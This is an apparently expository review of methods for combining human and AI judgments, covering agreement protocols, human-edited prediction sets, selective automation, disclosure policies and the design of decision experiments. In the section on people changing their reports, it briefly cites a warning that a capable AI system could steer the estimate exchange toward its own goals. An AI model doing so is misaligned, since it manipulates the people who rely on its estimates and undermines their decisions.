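The person and the model could also exchange estimates several times, each revising in response to the other, instead of having a formula combine their estimates once. The idea goes back to a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that if two ideal reasoners start from the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal.

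Real doctors aren't ideal reasoners. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumption that they are with a weaker one that software can meet.

1. The model gives an estimate for the case.
2. The person sees it and gives an estimate of their own.
3. If the two estimates differ by less than a chosen amount ε, the exchange ends and the latest estimate stands.
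4. Otherwise, the software revises the model's estimate in response to the person's, and the exchange continues in turns.
5. When the outcome becomes known, both parties can learn from it for later cases.

Both parties must be *conversation-calibrated*, meaning that each party's estimates in every round are calibrated among the cases where the other party's previous estimate was about the same. This condition is much like multicalibration applied to every round.

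In the bedside example, the model's first estimate is 0.30. A conversation-calibrated doctor who sees the sign answers 0.75, and one who doesn't see it answers 0.125. The model has no further information to add to either answer, so the final estimate combines all of the doctor's and the model's information.

Such exchanges provably end quickly because each large disagreement leads to a large reduction in error. If the doctor moves from 0.30 to 0.75, and 75% of such patients are sick, the expected squared error for these patients falls by 0.45², or about 0.20. Squared error can't fall below zero, so large disagreements must soon stop.

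Collina and colleagues prove that with enough cases, all but a share δ of the exchanges end within 2/(δε²) rounds, where ε is how close the two estimates must be for an exchange to end. While at least that share of exchanges is still going, each extra round lowers the average squared error by about δε². For the estimates to come within 0.1 of each other in 90% of cases, the limit is 2,000 rounds. Many exchanges will be far shorter, as the bedside one is, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

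The guarantee also requires the doctor to be conversation-calibrated. Collina and colleagues give an algorithm that can make any model meet this condition, but no algorithm can do the same for a person. The radiologists who treated the model's predictions as independent of their own reading would not have met it.

### When agreement gathers all the information

Two parties can also agree too early. In the earlier example of the two coin tosses, a person who sees one coin and a model that has the result of the other both give a probability of one half, so they agree immediately without combining their information.

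*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that rules this out. If some rule using both parties' data predicts better than a constant guess, then some rule using only one party's data must do so too, even if only slightly. The coins don't meet this condition because each is useless alone.

Linear formulas, which multiply each piece of data by a weight and add up the results, pass this test if the weights are bounded. In the long run, the final estimates are then about as accurate as the best linear formula that uses everything both parties know, although neither has shown the other any data. Progress may be slow, because even for ideal reasoners the guaranteed gap in accuracy shrinks with the sixth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds.

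Collina and colleagues also prove that a single exchange of first estimates may not be enough, even when linear formulas are the best possible. Suppose that a model estimates a patient's temperature from a thermometer, and only the nurse knows how far off the thermometer is today. Knowing the error alone doesn't help the nurse estimate the patient's temperature, so the nurse's first estimate would be the average for all patients. No weighted combination of the two estimates can recover the true temperature. But a nurse who sees the model's estimate first can work out the thermometer's reading from it and subtract the error.

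The protocol avoids the limit that Peng and colleagues proved because their theorem covers formulas applied to fixed predictions. In the protocol, each party responds to the other, and conversation calibration provides the missing information about how their estimates are related.

### Reporting a probability or an action

Doctors may find it easier to name an action than to give a probability, especially when there are a hundred possible conditions. In one version of the protocol, the parties exchange only recommended actions, which allows fewer rounds, in proportion to 1/(δε), but can leave out useful information.

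For example, neither the Spanish doctors' "sense of alarm" nor a score of 0.30 justifies treatment on its own. If the doctor and the model exchange only recommended actions, the recommendations match immediately and the patient goes untreated. If they exchange probabilities instead, the software can combine them into a probability of about 0.55, which is high enough for the doctor to treat.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a puzzle whose pieces are divided between two parties. When the parties exchange exact probabilities, each round adds one piece until they have used them all. When they exchange actions instead, they pass on only the first piece, and in a version with three pieces the final action is wrong for a quarter of the puzzles.

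The researchers also tested this with AI agents that each saw a different part of a maze. Probabilities that language models stated in words were often no better than actions. When the researchers used past results to correct these probabilities, the agents consistently did better. No people took part, but the finding suggests that asking a doctor for a percentage will help only if the software has learned what that doctor's percentages mean.

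### Letting the model edit the person's list

When a decision has many possible answers, people may prefer to give a short list. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the person proposes a list and the model turns it into a prediction set by removing unlikely answers and adding ones the person missed.

The designer sets two error rates, ε and δ. When the person's list contains the right answer, the final set may drop it in at most a share ε of those cases. When the list lacks the right answer, the final set must include it in at least a share 1 − δ of those cases. Noorani and colleagues prove that the smallest sets that meet both requirements use two thresholds, one for answers on the person's list and one for all others.

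To find the thresholds, the software splits past cases into those where the person's list contained the right answer and those where it didn't. For each case, it calculates the usual non-conformity score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer. The threshold for listed answers is the score that a share 1 − ε of the first group falls at or below, and the threshold for other answers is the score that a share 1 − δ of the second group falls at or below. Both include a small correction for the number of cases.

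Suppose the thresholds are 0.95 for listed answers and 0.75 for the rest. The software then keeps any listed answer with a model confidence of at least 0.05, and adds any other answer with a confidence of at least 0.25. A doctor lists conditions A and B, and the model's confidence is 0.60 for A, 0.02 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.08 for D. The final set contains A and C.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on blurry photographs with 16 possible labels and on synthetic patient records. The table shows how often each set contained the right answer and how many answers it had on average. For the last column, they aimed to include the right answer about as often as the combined set did.

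| Task and length of the person's list | Person's list | Combined set | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one label | 72%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.36 | 88%, 1.48 |
| Photographs, two labels | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
| Diagnoses with GPT-5, one condition | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
| Diagnoses with GPT-5, up to two conditions | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |
| Diagnoses with GPT-4o, up to two conditions | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |

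The combined sets covered more than the person's lists and were shorter than the model's sets. With a good model, they could also be shorter than the person's lists. GPT-4o, a weaker model, raised coverage only by making the lists longer.

In these tests, the "person's" list came from many people's pooled labels for the photographs and from a rule-based diagnostic program for the patients. The results show that lists from two sources can improve each other, but they don't show how doctors would use the final set, because no experts worked with the system.

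The right answers that the software removes are always those to which the model assigns the least confidence, which is a problem when the doctor has private information. If a doctor lists a rare disease because of something the patient said, the model lacks that information, so the software may remove the disease. Even if ε is only 5%, the errors may fall mostly on cases in which the doctor knew something relevant that was unavailable to the model. Letting the doctor protect an answer from removal would avoid this, but the sets would be longer if doctors protected too many answers.

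### People's responses to an edited list

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several rounds and tests it with 50 people. Participants looked at a cluttered image for one second and gave a range of three numbers for how many shapes of a certain kind it contained. They then saw the AI assistant's set, looked at the image again for half a second and revised their range. After the assistant updated its set, they gave a final answer.

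People often made mistakes by following the assistant. In one version, participants whose initial range included the right number dropped it in 35.3% of trials when the assistant's set left it out, compared with 5.1% when the set kept it. The sets also helped people correct their own mistakes. In another version, participants who had missed the right number found it in 35.8% of trials when the assistant included it, compared with 6.4% when it did not.

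Some of this difference may arise because the assistant erred on harder images, where people were less sure. But Noorani and colleagues also randomly assigned people to versions with different error limits. People abandoned right answers more often with the version that allowed more wrong removals, so the designer's choice of ε seems to affect the final decision.

### The price of asking

All these methods take time. Requiring a doctor to record a first judgment adds a task for every patient, and exchanging estimates adds more work. The software can reduce this work by asking only when the answer could change the decision. In the bedside example, the sign never justifies treating a patient with a score of 0.02, so the doctor needs to report it for only half the patients.

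A first judgment may also *anchor* people, meaning that they stay too close to it after seeing better evidence. Everyone in the card game and the shape-counting experiment gave a first answer, so neither study could measure this effect. People who are asked only to adjust the model's estimate don't commit to an answer of their own, but they see the model's estimate first and may anchor on that instead.

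Software can correct for anchoring if the anchoring is consistent. Suppose a doctor sees the model's estimate of 0.30 and should answer 0.75, but always moves only halfway and answers 0.525. Among past patients with a model estimate of 0.30 and a doctor's answer of 0.525, 75% will have been sick, so the software can display 0.75. Shi and colleagues prove that such a correction recovers the right probability in their puzzle, provided that different true probabilities never lead to the same report. A doctor who anchors strongly on some days and weakly on others breaks this condition.

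People may also change their reports to get the result they want. If a planner discovers that the software halves their adjustments, they may start doubling them. Collina and colleagues assume that both parties are honest, and they warn that a capable AI system could also steer the exchange toward its own goals. Scoring people's reports with a rule such as the Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but this works only if people care more about the score than about getting the result they want. Letting people make the final decision gives them less reason to exaggerate.

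The online version of Noorani and colleagues' method adjusts the thresholds after every case, so the error rates stay near their targets even if people change how they make their lists. But it can't replace information that people stop giving. If a doctor lists every condition to be safe, the list will always include the right one, but the final set will depend on the model alone.

The most serious obstacle is often the number of cases. With three confidence levels and eight groups of scores, multicalibration has to estimate 24 probabilities. With 100 cases for each, the margin of error is about ±9 percentage points for a probability of 0.30. One doctor would need to supply 2,400 cases with known outcomes, while most of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment read 60. The agreement protocol is far more demanding. On the order of a billion cases would be enough to guarantee estimates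 within 0.1 of each other in 90% of cases.

Designers can pool the records of many experts, as the card-game researchers did. The probabilities will then be right for the average expert but may be wrong for an individual, since one doctor's "high confidence" may mean 90% and another's 50%. Designers can also use fewer groups, which leaves fewer probabilities to estimate. In the bedside example, two scores and a yes-or-no question about the sign leave only four.

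The edited lists need only two thresholds, but the threshold for adding answers depends on cases the person got wrong, which are rare for a good expert. To recover the right answer in 95% of such cases, the software needs data from at least 19 of them. With fewer, it would have to add every possible answer. A doctor whose lists are right 87% of the time would need about 146 cases to produce 19 misses. Until an expert has a record that long, it is probably more dependable to ask for a specific fact the model lacks and use pooled data to decide how much that fact should count.

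## Deciding which cases to automate, which to delegate and what to disclose

Asking people for their judgment takes time, and learning how to use their answers requires many past cases, so a designer should decide which cases need a person. The model could decide the rest alone. For the cases that go to a person, the designer needs a *disclosure policy*, a rule for what the person learns about the model's estimate. The display could show the exact probability, a rougher version such as "high" or "low", or nothing.

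The designer has to decide together which cases to automate, which to delegate and what to disclose, because what people see changes how well they decide. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a method for this that needs only one kind of data about people's behavior. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment.

### People's accuracy at each score

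The method applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. A calibrated model gives a probability x that the answer is yes, and V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x answers correctly. To estimate V, a designer can show people the model's probabilities for many cases with known answers and measure how often people answer correctly at each value of x.

A model deciding alone would answer yes when x is above 0.5 and no otherwise, and would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The designer should automate a case when V(x), the accuracy of people who see x, is below max(x, 1 − x). For example, if people who see 0.9 are right only 80% of the time, they are rejecting too many correct answers and the model should decide. If people who see 0.5 are right 62% of the time, they should decide, because the model would be right only half the time.

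Since an ideal user would never do worse than the model, automation can raise accuracy in this framework only when people misuse the model.

The same comparison works with unequal losses if the designer replaces accuracy with expected loss. In the bedside example, one doctor relies on the sign and ignores the score. For patients with a score of 0.02, this doctor's average loss is 0.43, compared with 0.12 if the software rules out treatment. For patients with a score of 0.30, the doctor's average loss is 0.82, compared with 1.80 for the software. The software should therefore decide the low-score cases and the doctor the others. Binding 95% prediction sets produced the same division and the same overall loss of 0.47 per patient.

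### When to show the exact score

The shape of V determines how much to disclose in the cases that people decide. Suppose half the cases have a score of 0.2 and half have 0.8, and people who see these scores are right 75% of the time. If the display instead shows the average, 0.5, for every case, people are right 62% of the time, so the exact scores are better. Showing exact scores is never worse than showing their average when V is *convex*, meaning that it curves upward, so its value at an average score is never higher than the average of its values at the separate scores.

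V may not be convex if people make less effort when the model's score seems to settle the answer. Suppose people who see 0.4 or 0.6 rarely look anything up and are right 62% of the time, while people who see 0.5 check carefully and are right 70% of the time. If 0.4 and 0.6 are equally common, the designer should show 0.5 for both. This is honest, because the answer is yes in half of the combined cases. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment with recruiters in which a less precise AI signal led to more accurate decisions, apparently for this reason.

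The best accuracy available at each score x is the highest of V(x), x and 1 − x. To find the best policy in general, the designer looks for the grouping of scores that maximizes the average of this accuracy. If V is convex, no grouping helps, so the designer automates where V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x) and shows the exact score everywhere else.

### Why one curve can be enough

A designer who knows V can predict the accuracy of untried policies only if people's accuracy depends on the probability they see and on nothing else about the policy. This is a strong assumption. It requires that people who see 0.7 be right equally often whether the model scored every case 0.7 or the 0.7 is an average of cases scored 0.5 and 0.9. It also requires that the wording of the display make no difference.

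The assumption can hold even when people give the model too little weight, overrate their own evidence or make less effort when the score is high, as long as these responses depend only on the probability shown. It also holds for an ideal user whose own information is independent of the model's once the true answer is known.

When the person and the model share evidence, the displayed score alone usually doesn't determine V, the person's accuracy. In the extreme case, the person knows exactly what the model knows. If the model's score is 0.5 in every case and the display shows it, the person is right half the time, so V(0.5) is 0.5. If the score is 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, and the display shows only the average of 0.5, the person already knows every answer and is always right, so V(0.5) is 1.

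A hospital should therefore be careful about using the method for radiologists, who read the same image the model uses. Even if the assumption fails, showing the exact score is still the best policy for the cases people decide, as long as more detail about the score improves their accuracy on average.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tried the method on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 adults in the United States each judged 30 statements from a database of 41,969 that annotators had written using Wikipedia articles. About 65% of the statements were true. For each statement, participants saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was true and a link to a Google search, gave their own probability, and then saw the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance to win another $20. That chance rose with their accuracy.

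GPT-4o had no internet access. The researchers calibrated its raw scores by sorting them into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had copied the model (73.3%). But how they compared with the model depended heavily on its score. When the model's score was 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, much more often than the model. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they were less accurate than the model alone. The estimated curve was approximately convex, so the best policy was to automate cases with scores outside that range and show people the exact score for the rest.

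In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) used the curve to predict the accuracy of this policy and several others. They registered the policies they would test, and the next month 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under every policy. The accuracy figures in the table cover all statements, including those the model decided.

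| Cases the model decides | What people see in the others | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 or above 0.69 | The exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Up to 0.39 or from 0.68 | Only the average score, 0.57 | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| None | The exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| None | One of three levels ("stoplight") | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| None | Only the share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |

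Selective automation with disclosure was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than disclosure alone and 1.6 points more accurate than full automation. Both differences were statistically significant, so the model and the people were both useful. Most of the gain came from dividing the work between them. Once the model had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its scores for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. V is fairly flat in the middle range, so it makes little difference whether people see a score of 0.45 or 0.60.

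Dividing the work also saved time. People who saw the exact score for every statement spent an average of 44.6 seconds on each. With selective automation and disclosure, the average fell to about 20 seconds, counting statements the model decided as zero seconds.

The *stoplight* policy sorts scores into three ranges and shows people the average of the range (0.24, 0.57 or 0.81). People did as well with it as with exact scores. An organization that prefers red, yellow and green labels may lose little by using them, although the experiment tested only numbers.

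The predictions for both automation policies and the stoplight were close. People who saw only the share of true statements did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements that GPT-4o was confident about were also slightly easier for people. That breaks the assumption behind V only mildly, since the person's and the model's assessments had a correlation of just 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. These correlations may be low partly because people could search the web and GPT-4o could not.

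Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that the best formula for combining people's stated probabilities with the model's would be 75.3% accurate, hardly more than selective automation achieved. For this task, a designer would gain little by collecting people's estimates and exchanging them with the model's.

### Overconfidence and reduced effort

People may have failed to follow a confident model because they distrusted it or because they trusted themselves too much. To tell which, the researchers compared how strongly people responded to the model and to their own evidence with how an ideal user would have responded. Correcting only people's excessive confidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2. Correcting only their response to the model would have raised it by 0.1 points.

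The raw answers also suggest overconfidence. People were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true.

The radiologists in the radiology experiment showed the opposite pattern. They gave the model far too little weight but did not overrate themselves. In that experiment's formula, an ideal user gives each source a weight of 1. By the same formula, the fact-checkers gave the model 0.8 and themselves 1.6. With a weight of 1.6, evidence that should move someone from 50% to 75% moves them to about 85%.

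Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overestimate themselves. This is a hypothesis, since the two studies also differed in task, model and method of estimation. If it is right, evidence that the model is accurate might help the radiologists, though they would still count shared evidence twice. It would do little for the fact-checkers, who need to learn how often they are wrong when they feel sure.

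People also worked less when the model seemed certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 1 than on one with a score of 0.5. This reduced effort did little harm. It made people's own evidence an estimated 2.7 percentage points less accurate on statements scored below 0.25, and the researchers found almost no effect elsewhere. A task that depends more on careful checking could give a different result.

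A designer might try to overcome people's resistance by exaggerating the model's confidence, for example by showing 1 whenever the true score is 0.75 or higher. The researchers calculated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people believed the displayed scores. But once people learned what the exaggerated scores meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for true scores, because the exaggeration hides real differences between cases.

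### Learning to defer

Another way to divide cases is *learning to defer*, which *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. The designer trains a predictor together with a rule that sends a case to an expert when the expert is likely to do better. The rule can use everything recorded about the case, not only the model's probability. If radiologists are particularly good at reading one kind of X-ray, the rule can learn to send them those images.

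Its usual weakness is that it treats the expert's accuracy on each case as fixed, even though the division of work changes what people believe. Suppose the software classifies a statement as true whenever the score is above 0.58 and leaves the rest to people. People who know this rule will realize that the remaining statements are less likely to be true, and will judge them differently. Agarwal and colleagues' curve predicts that they would judge 65.3% of these statements correctly. A forecast based on how accurately people judged the same statements without this knowledge would be 61.2%.

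The researchers did not test that policy, but they could make a similar comparison for the stoplight. In its lowest range, people were correct about 73% of the time, as the curve had predicted. A designer who relied on people's accuracy without the model's help in that range would have expected 61%.

An expert can look useless if we ignore how delegating cases changes the expert's decisions. In the bedside example, the Spanish doctors' "sense of alarm" never justified treatment by itself, so a deferral rule trained on their past decisions would not consult them. But if the software handles the patients with a score of 0.02 and the doctors know that the others have a 30% risk, alarm is enough to justify treatment.

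An expert's accuracy can also change for other reasons, such as fatigue. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier methods don't account for this. Their method tracks the expert's recent accuracy, so it would send the expert fewer cases after a sudden run of errors. It divided cases between the model and the expert better than earlier methods did when the expert's reliability changed over time.

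Sending each case to one party also wastes information when neither knows enough alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the expert and the machine are each right half the time, and no way of dividing the cases between them can raise that accuracy. Asking the expert for the missing fact and combining it with the machine's signal would be more accurate. The two coin tosses described earlier have the same structure.

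Still, dividing cases may be the best option when people combine evidence badly. An early version of the radiology study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), concluded that unless a hospital can correct the radiologists' mistakes, it should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the model, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the model.

### When a yes or no works better than a score

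Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, reach a different conclusion about disclosure. They find that when a person must make the final decision, they can do better with a yes or no than with the exact score.

Showing less information can sometimes improve decisions. Suppose a loan specialist's own reading of an application adds nothing to the model's score but leans toward denial, so the specialist approves only if the display implies at least a 0.7 chance of repayment. Half the applications score 0.55 and half score 0.95, and correct approvals and correct denials count equally. With exact scores, the specialist denies the 0.55 group and is right 45% of the time, but approves the 0.95 group and is right 95% of the time, for an average of 70%. If the display shows only that the score is above 0.5, the average chance of repayment is 0.75, so the specialist approves everyone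 and is right 75% of the time. Grouping the scores helps because the specialist can no longer pick out the weaker applications and mistakenly deny them. In Agarwal and colleagues' terms, this specialist's V is not convex.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the best cutoff for a yes-or-no signal is close to the one the model would use if it decided alone. The result requires that small changes in the cutoff hardly affect who follows the signal, and that the people who follow it have seen roughly typical cases.

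The test involved 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Under each condition, each specialist judged ten real applications with known outcomes. A model trained on about 300,000 applicants had all the information the specialists saw and more, and their judgments didn't improve on its score.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The application only | 67.8% |
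| The exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 66.6% |

The theory recommended the cutoff of 50, and specialists did significantly better with it than in any other condition. They were also about 7% faster with it than with the exact score. The other cutoffs did no better than the exact score, so simplifying the display isn't enough to improve performance. Even with the best signal, the specialists performed well below the 82% that the model would have achieved alone.

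The two experiments' results probably differ because the fact-checkers could find evidence that GPT-4o lacked, while the specialists had nothing to add. Exact scores let the fact-checkers judge when their evidence should outweigh the model's answer. For the specialists, the best display was the one that got them to follow the model most often. This explanation fits the fact-checking data, in which the best policy became a yes-or-no signal with a cutoff of about 0.52 when Agarwal and colleagues changed the goal from accuracy to agreement with the model. Wording may also have contributed, since "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50" sounds like a recommendation, while the fact-checkers saw only probabilities.

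Different people may need different cutoffs. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that personal cutoffs would raise the specialists' accuracy by another 2.5 points. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered an experiment to compare personal cutoffs with a common one. But in the fact-checking data, separate policies for more and less careful participants hardly improved the predicted accuracy.

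### Recommendations for the cases people find hard

A designer who knows roughly which cases people can judge for themselves can aim the model's advice at the others. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) divides the value of a recommendation into two parts. The *triage effect* is the result if people follow every recommendation they get and decide the remaining cases as they would without the algorithm. The *response effect* is the gain or loss when people depart from that behavior. Training an algorithm only to make good decisions by itself leaves out the response effect.

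A recommendation makes a difference only when it changes someone's decision. Before recommending that a manager hire a certain kind of applicant, the designer should therefore consider those the manager would reject without the algorithm's advice but hire with it, and ask how good they are. The average over all similar applicants can be misleading.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant had applied for, while the algorithm's only input was a personality type from A to E. All of the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. An ideal decision-maker would be right 76% of the time with either piece of information alone.

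The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring type E applicants because at least half of all type E applicants were good. The *complementary* algorithm left out the engineers, whom people could judge without help, and recommended against hiring type E applicants because most of the remaining ones were bad. The two algorithms gave the same advice for every other type.

| Recommendation | Correct decisions |
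|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | 76.2% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Ordinary, but silent on uncertain types | 78.8% |
| Complementary, but silent on uncertain types | 80.1% |

Changing the advice for one type of applicant therefore added more than five percentage points. Someone who followed the complementary advice blindly would have rejected good engineers, but participants often overrode it for engineers. The complementary version that withheld some recommendations would have been best for an ideal user, but real participants did no better with it than with the simpler complementary version, perhaps because it was harder to understand.

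The experiment's conditions were favorable because the designers knew exactly what participants knew, and everyone could see how jobs and personality types related to quality. Nobody in a real company has such complete information. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning from the mistakes people make without help, on the assumption that people are more willing to take advice in the cases they judge badly. This will not work if experts resist advice in the cases they get wrong.

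### What changes when the model improves

Because V describes people's behavior, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of a better model without a new experiment. They replaced GPT-4o's scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading mid-2026 model with web search. The table gives their estimates for 5,000 of the statements.

| Policy | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
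| People decide everything and see the score | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases people decide under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy still sends people about one statement in seven, but this raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point over full automation. Most of these statements have scores near the edge of the range assigned to people, where people do only slightly better than the model. People would have to check about 35 statements for each additional correct answer, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o, and an organization might reasonably decide that this is not worth the effort.

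The estimate assumes that V stays the same, so that people who see 0.5 from GPT-5.6 Sol are right 62% of the time, as they were with GPT-4o. For that to hold, what people find out for themselves must add as much to the new model as it did to the old one. This is doubtful, because people got much of their information from Google and Wikipedia, and the new model can search the web too. Statements that remain uncertain after the model's own search are probably hard for people as well, so the benefit of consulting people may be even smaller than estimated.

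Errors in the database complicate the comparison. The researchers checked 20 of the new model's apparent mistakes and found that 12 involved wrong or ambiguous labels, so its true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%.

In Amin and colleagues' theory, too, whether a model helps people, harms their decisions or should replace them depends on its capability and on how much of its information they already have. The fact-checking estimates apply to a task where almost everything people know is available online. Even a better chest X-ray model doesn't capture how the patient looked walking in, so a doctor's private information could stay valuable for much longer.

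### When a person has to decide

Many organizations can't automate even the cases where automation would raise accuracy. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe how American mortgage lenders use software to label applications with terms such as "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer", but remain liable for loans that break the rules, whatever the software recommended. Lenders also worry about discrimination claims under the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because they would struggle to defend a decision that nobody can explain. In the European Union, the AI Act requires human oversight of some systems. *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) reports that banks use AI for routine work on loan files but leave people to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans.

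Disclosure matters much more when people must decide every case. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the model's score added almost nothing when the model decided the cases it was confident about, but added 3.5 percentage points when people decided everything. If people have useful information that the model lacks, the designer should show them the exact score or a few well-chosen levels. If they have none and tend to resist the model, a yes-or-no signal based on the model's own cutoff may work better.

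Requiring people to make the decision also becomes worse for accuracy as models improve. With GPT-4o, people who saw the score were slightly more accurate than the model alone, so the requirement did not reduce accuracy compared with full automation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%, according to the estimates above. A regulator may still think the requirement worthwhile for accountability or the right to an explanation, but should know that it can increase errors.

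Much of that loss comes from people overruling the model when it is right. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a study of loan decisions in which human reviewers improved on an algorithm by making a few well-chosen corrections. They disagreed more often when the algorithm's reasons did not fit the case, and these disagreements usually improved the decision. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. An organization that must keep people in charge could therefore show them the model's reasons and ask them to name the specific fact that justifies an override.

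The hospital should also decide in advance who is accountable for a mistake. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unclear accountability among the risks of systems where a model and a person share decisions. A doctor who expects blame only for overruling the model has a reason to follow it even after seeing the bedside sign. The hospital then loses the information that was its reason for keeping the doctor in charge.

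## Testing whether the design works

After choosing a display, a way of collecting doctors' observations and a division of cases, a hospital still needs to test them together. Doctors will make errors in any trial, because both they and the model lack some relevant information. The hospital has to work out how many of those errors a better design would prevent.

In the bedside example, of every 1,000 patients, an ideal doctor who uses both the score and the sign still misses 55 who are sick and treats 35 who are healthy. If doctors in a trial made the same 90 errors, a new display could not help, and the hospital would need new information, such as another test. If they did much worse with the same signals, the design or the training would be at fault. A trial therefore needs to compare the doctors' results with the rational benchmark, which is the expected loss of an ideal user.

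### Why counting right answers misleads

Many experiments count how often people's decisions turn out to be right. Even the ideal doctor makes 90 mistakes by that measure, although nobody could have made better decisions with the same evidence.

Counting right answers also ignores that some errors do more harm than others. If a missed disease has a loss of 12 instead of 6, a doctor who has only the score should treat everyone with a score of 0.30. That policy is right for 64% of patients, while treating nobody is right for 84%, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would pick the worse policy.

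Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following the model when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong. This definition has the same flaw. In the bedside example with the usual losses, the model's advice is never to treat, which conflicts with the sign for 196 patients. The ideal doctor follows the model for the 56 patients with a score of 0.02, seven of whom are sick, and overrules it for the other 140, 35 of whom are healthy. The usual definition would count the seven sick patients as cases of over-reliance and the 35 healthy ones as cases of under-reliance, even though nobody could improve on this doctor's decisions.

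It is better to score each decision by its expected loss, given what the person could have known, than by its actual outcome. This requires good estimates of the probabilities from past cases, but it removes the luck of which patients turn out to be ill, so the trial can be much smaller. Suppose a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference between doctors who use only the sign (a loss of 0.624) and doctors who use both signals well (0.47). It would need about 1,650 patients in each group if it scored actual outcomes, but about 260 if it scored expected losses. Differences between doctors would raise both numbers.

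### What participants must know before their errors count as bias

People may fall far short of the benchmark because they lacked the information to do better, even if they reasoned well. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can call errors biased only if an ideal decision-maker could have identified the best choice from the information participants were given. Participants need to know the possible actions and states, how their choices will be scored, and enough about how signals relate to states to work out the probabilities.

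In one of their examples, people decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Those who book gain $0.50 if the flight is on time and lose $1 if it is late. Those who don't book lose $0.50 if the flight is on time and gain $0.80 if it is late. With these payoffs, people should book only when the chance of a delay is below about 36%. Participants who don't know the payoffs might reasonably book whenever the chance of a delay is below 50%. Researchers who scored them by the payoffs would then find a bias that came from leaving the payoffs out of the instructions.

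Hullman and colleagues also imagine a study in which participants learn that a model is right 80% of the time and see its "confidence" in each prediction, but don't learn how often flights are late or exactly what the confidence means. Participants follow wrong predictions more often when they see explanations, so the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. That conclusion is unjustified because participants cannot work out the chance of a delay. The researchers could fix the study by telling participants how likely each prediction is to be correct, given the flight's features and the prediction itself, or by showing them enough past flights with known outcomes to estimate this.

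Few studies meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021, of which 39 had tasks with a right answer. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition. Only seven consistently used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyze their answers.

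When an experiment meets the standard, researchers can look for the source of the loss. People may start from the wrong base rate, misread the display, combine the evidence badly, or choose the wrong action for what they believe. Asking for a probability as well as an action helps separate these errors. Suppose a doctor sees the sign and a score of 0.30. If she reports a 75% chance of disease and still doesn't treat, her error is in choosing the action. If she reports 30%, she has probably ignored the sign.

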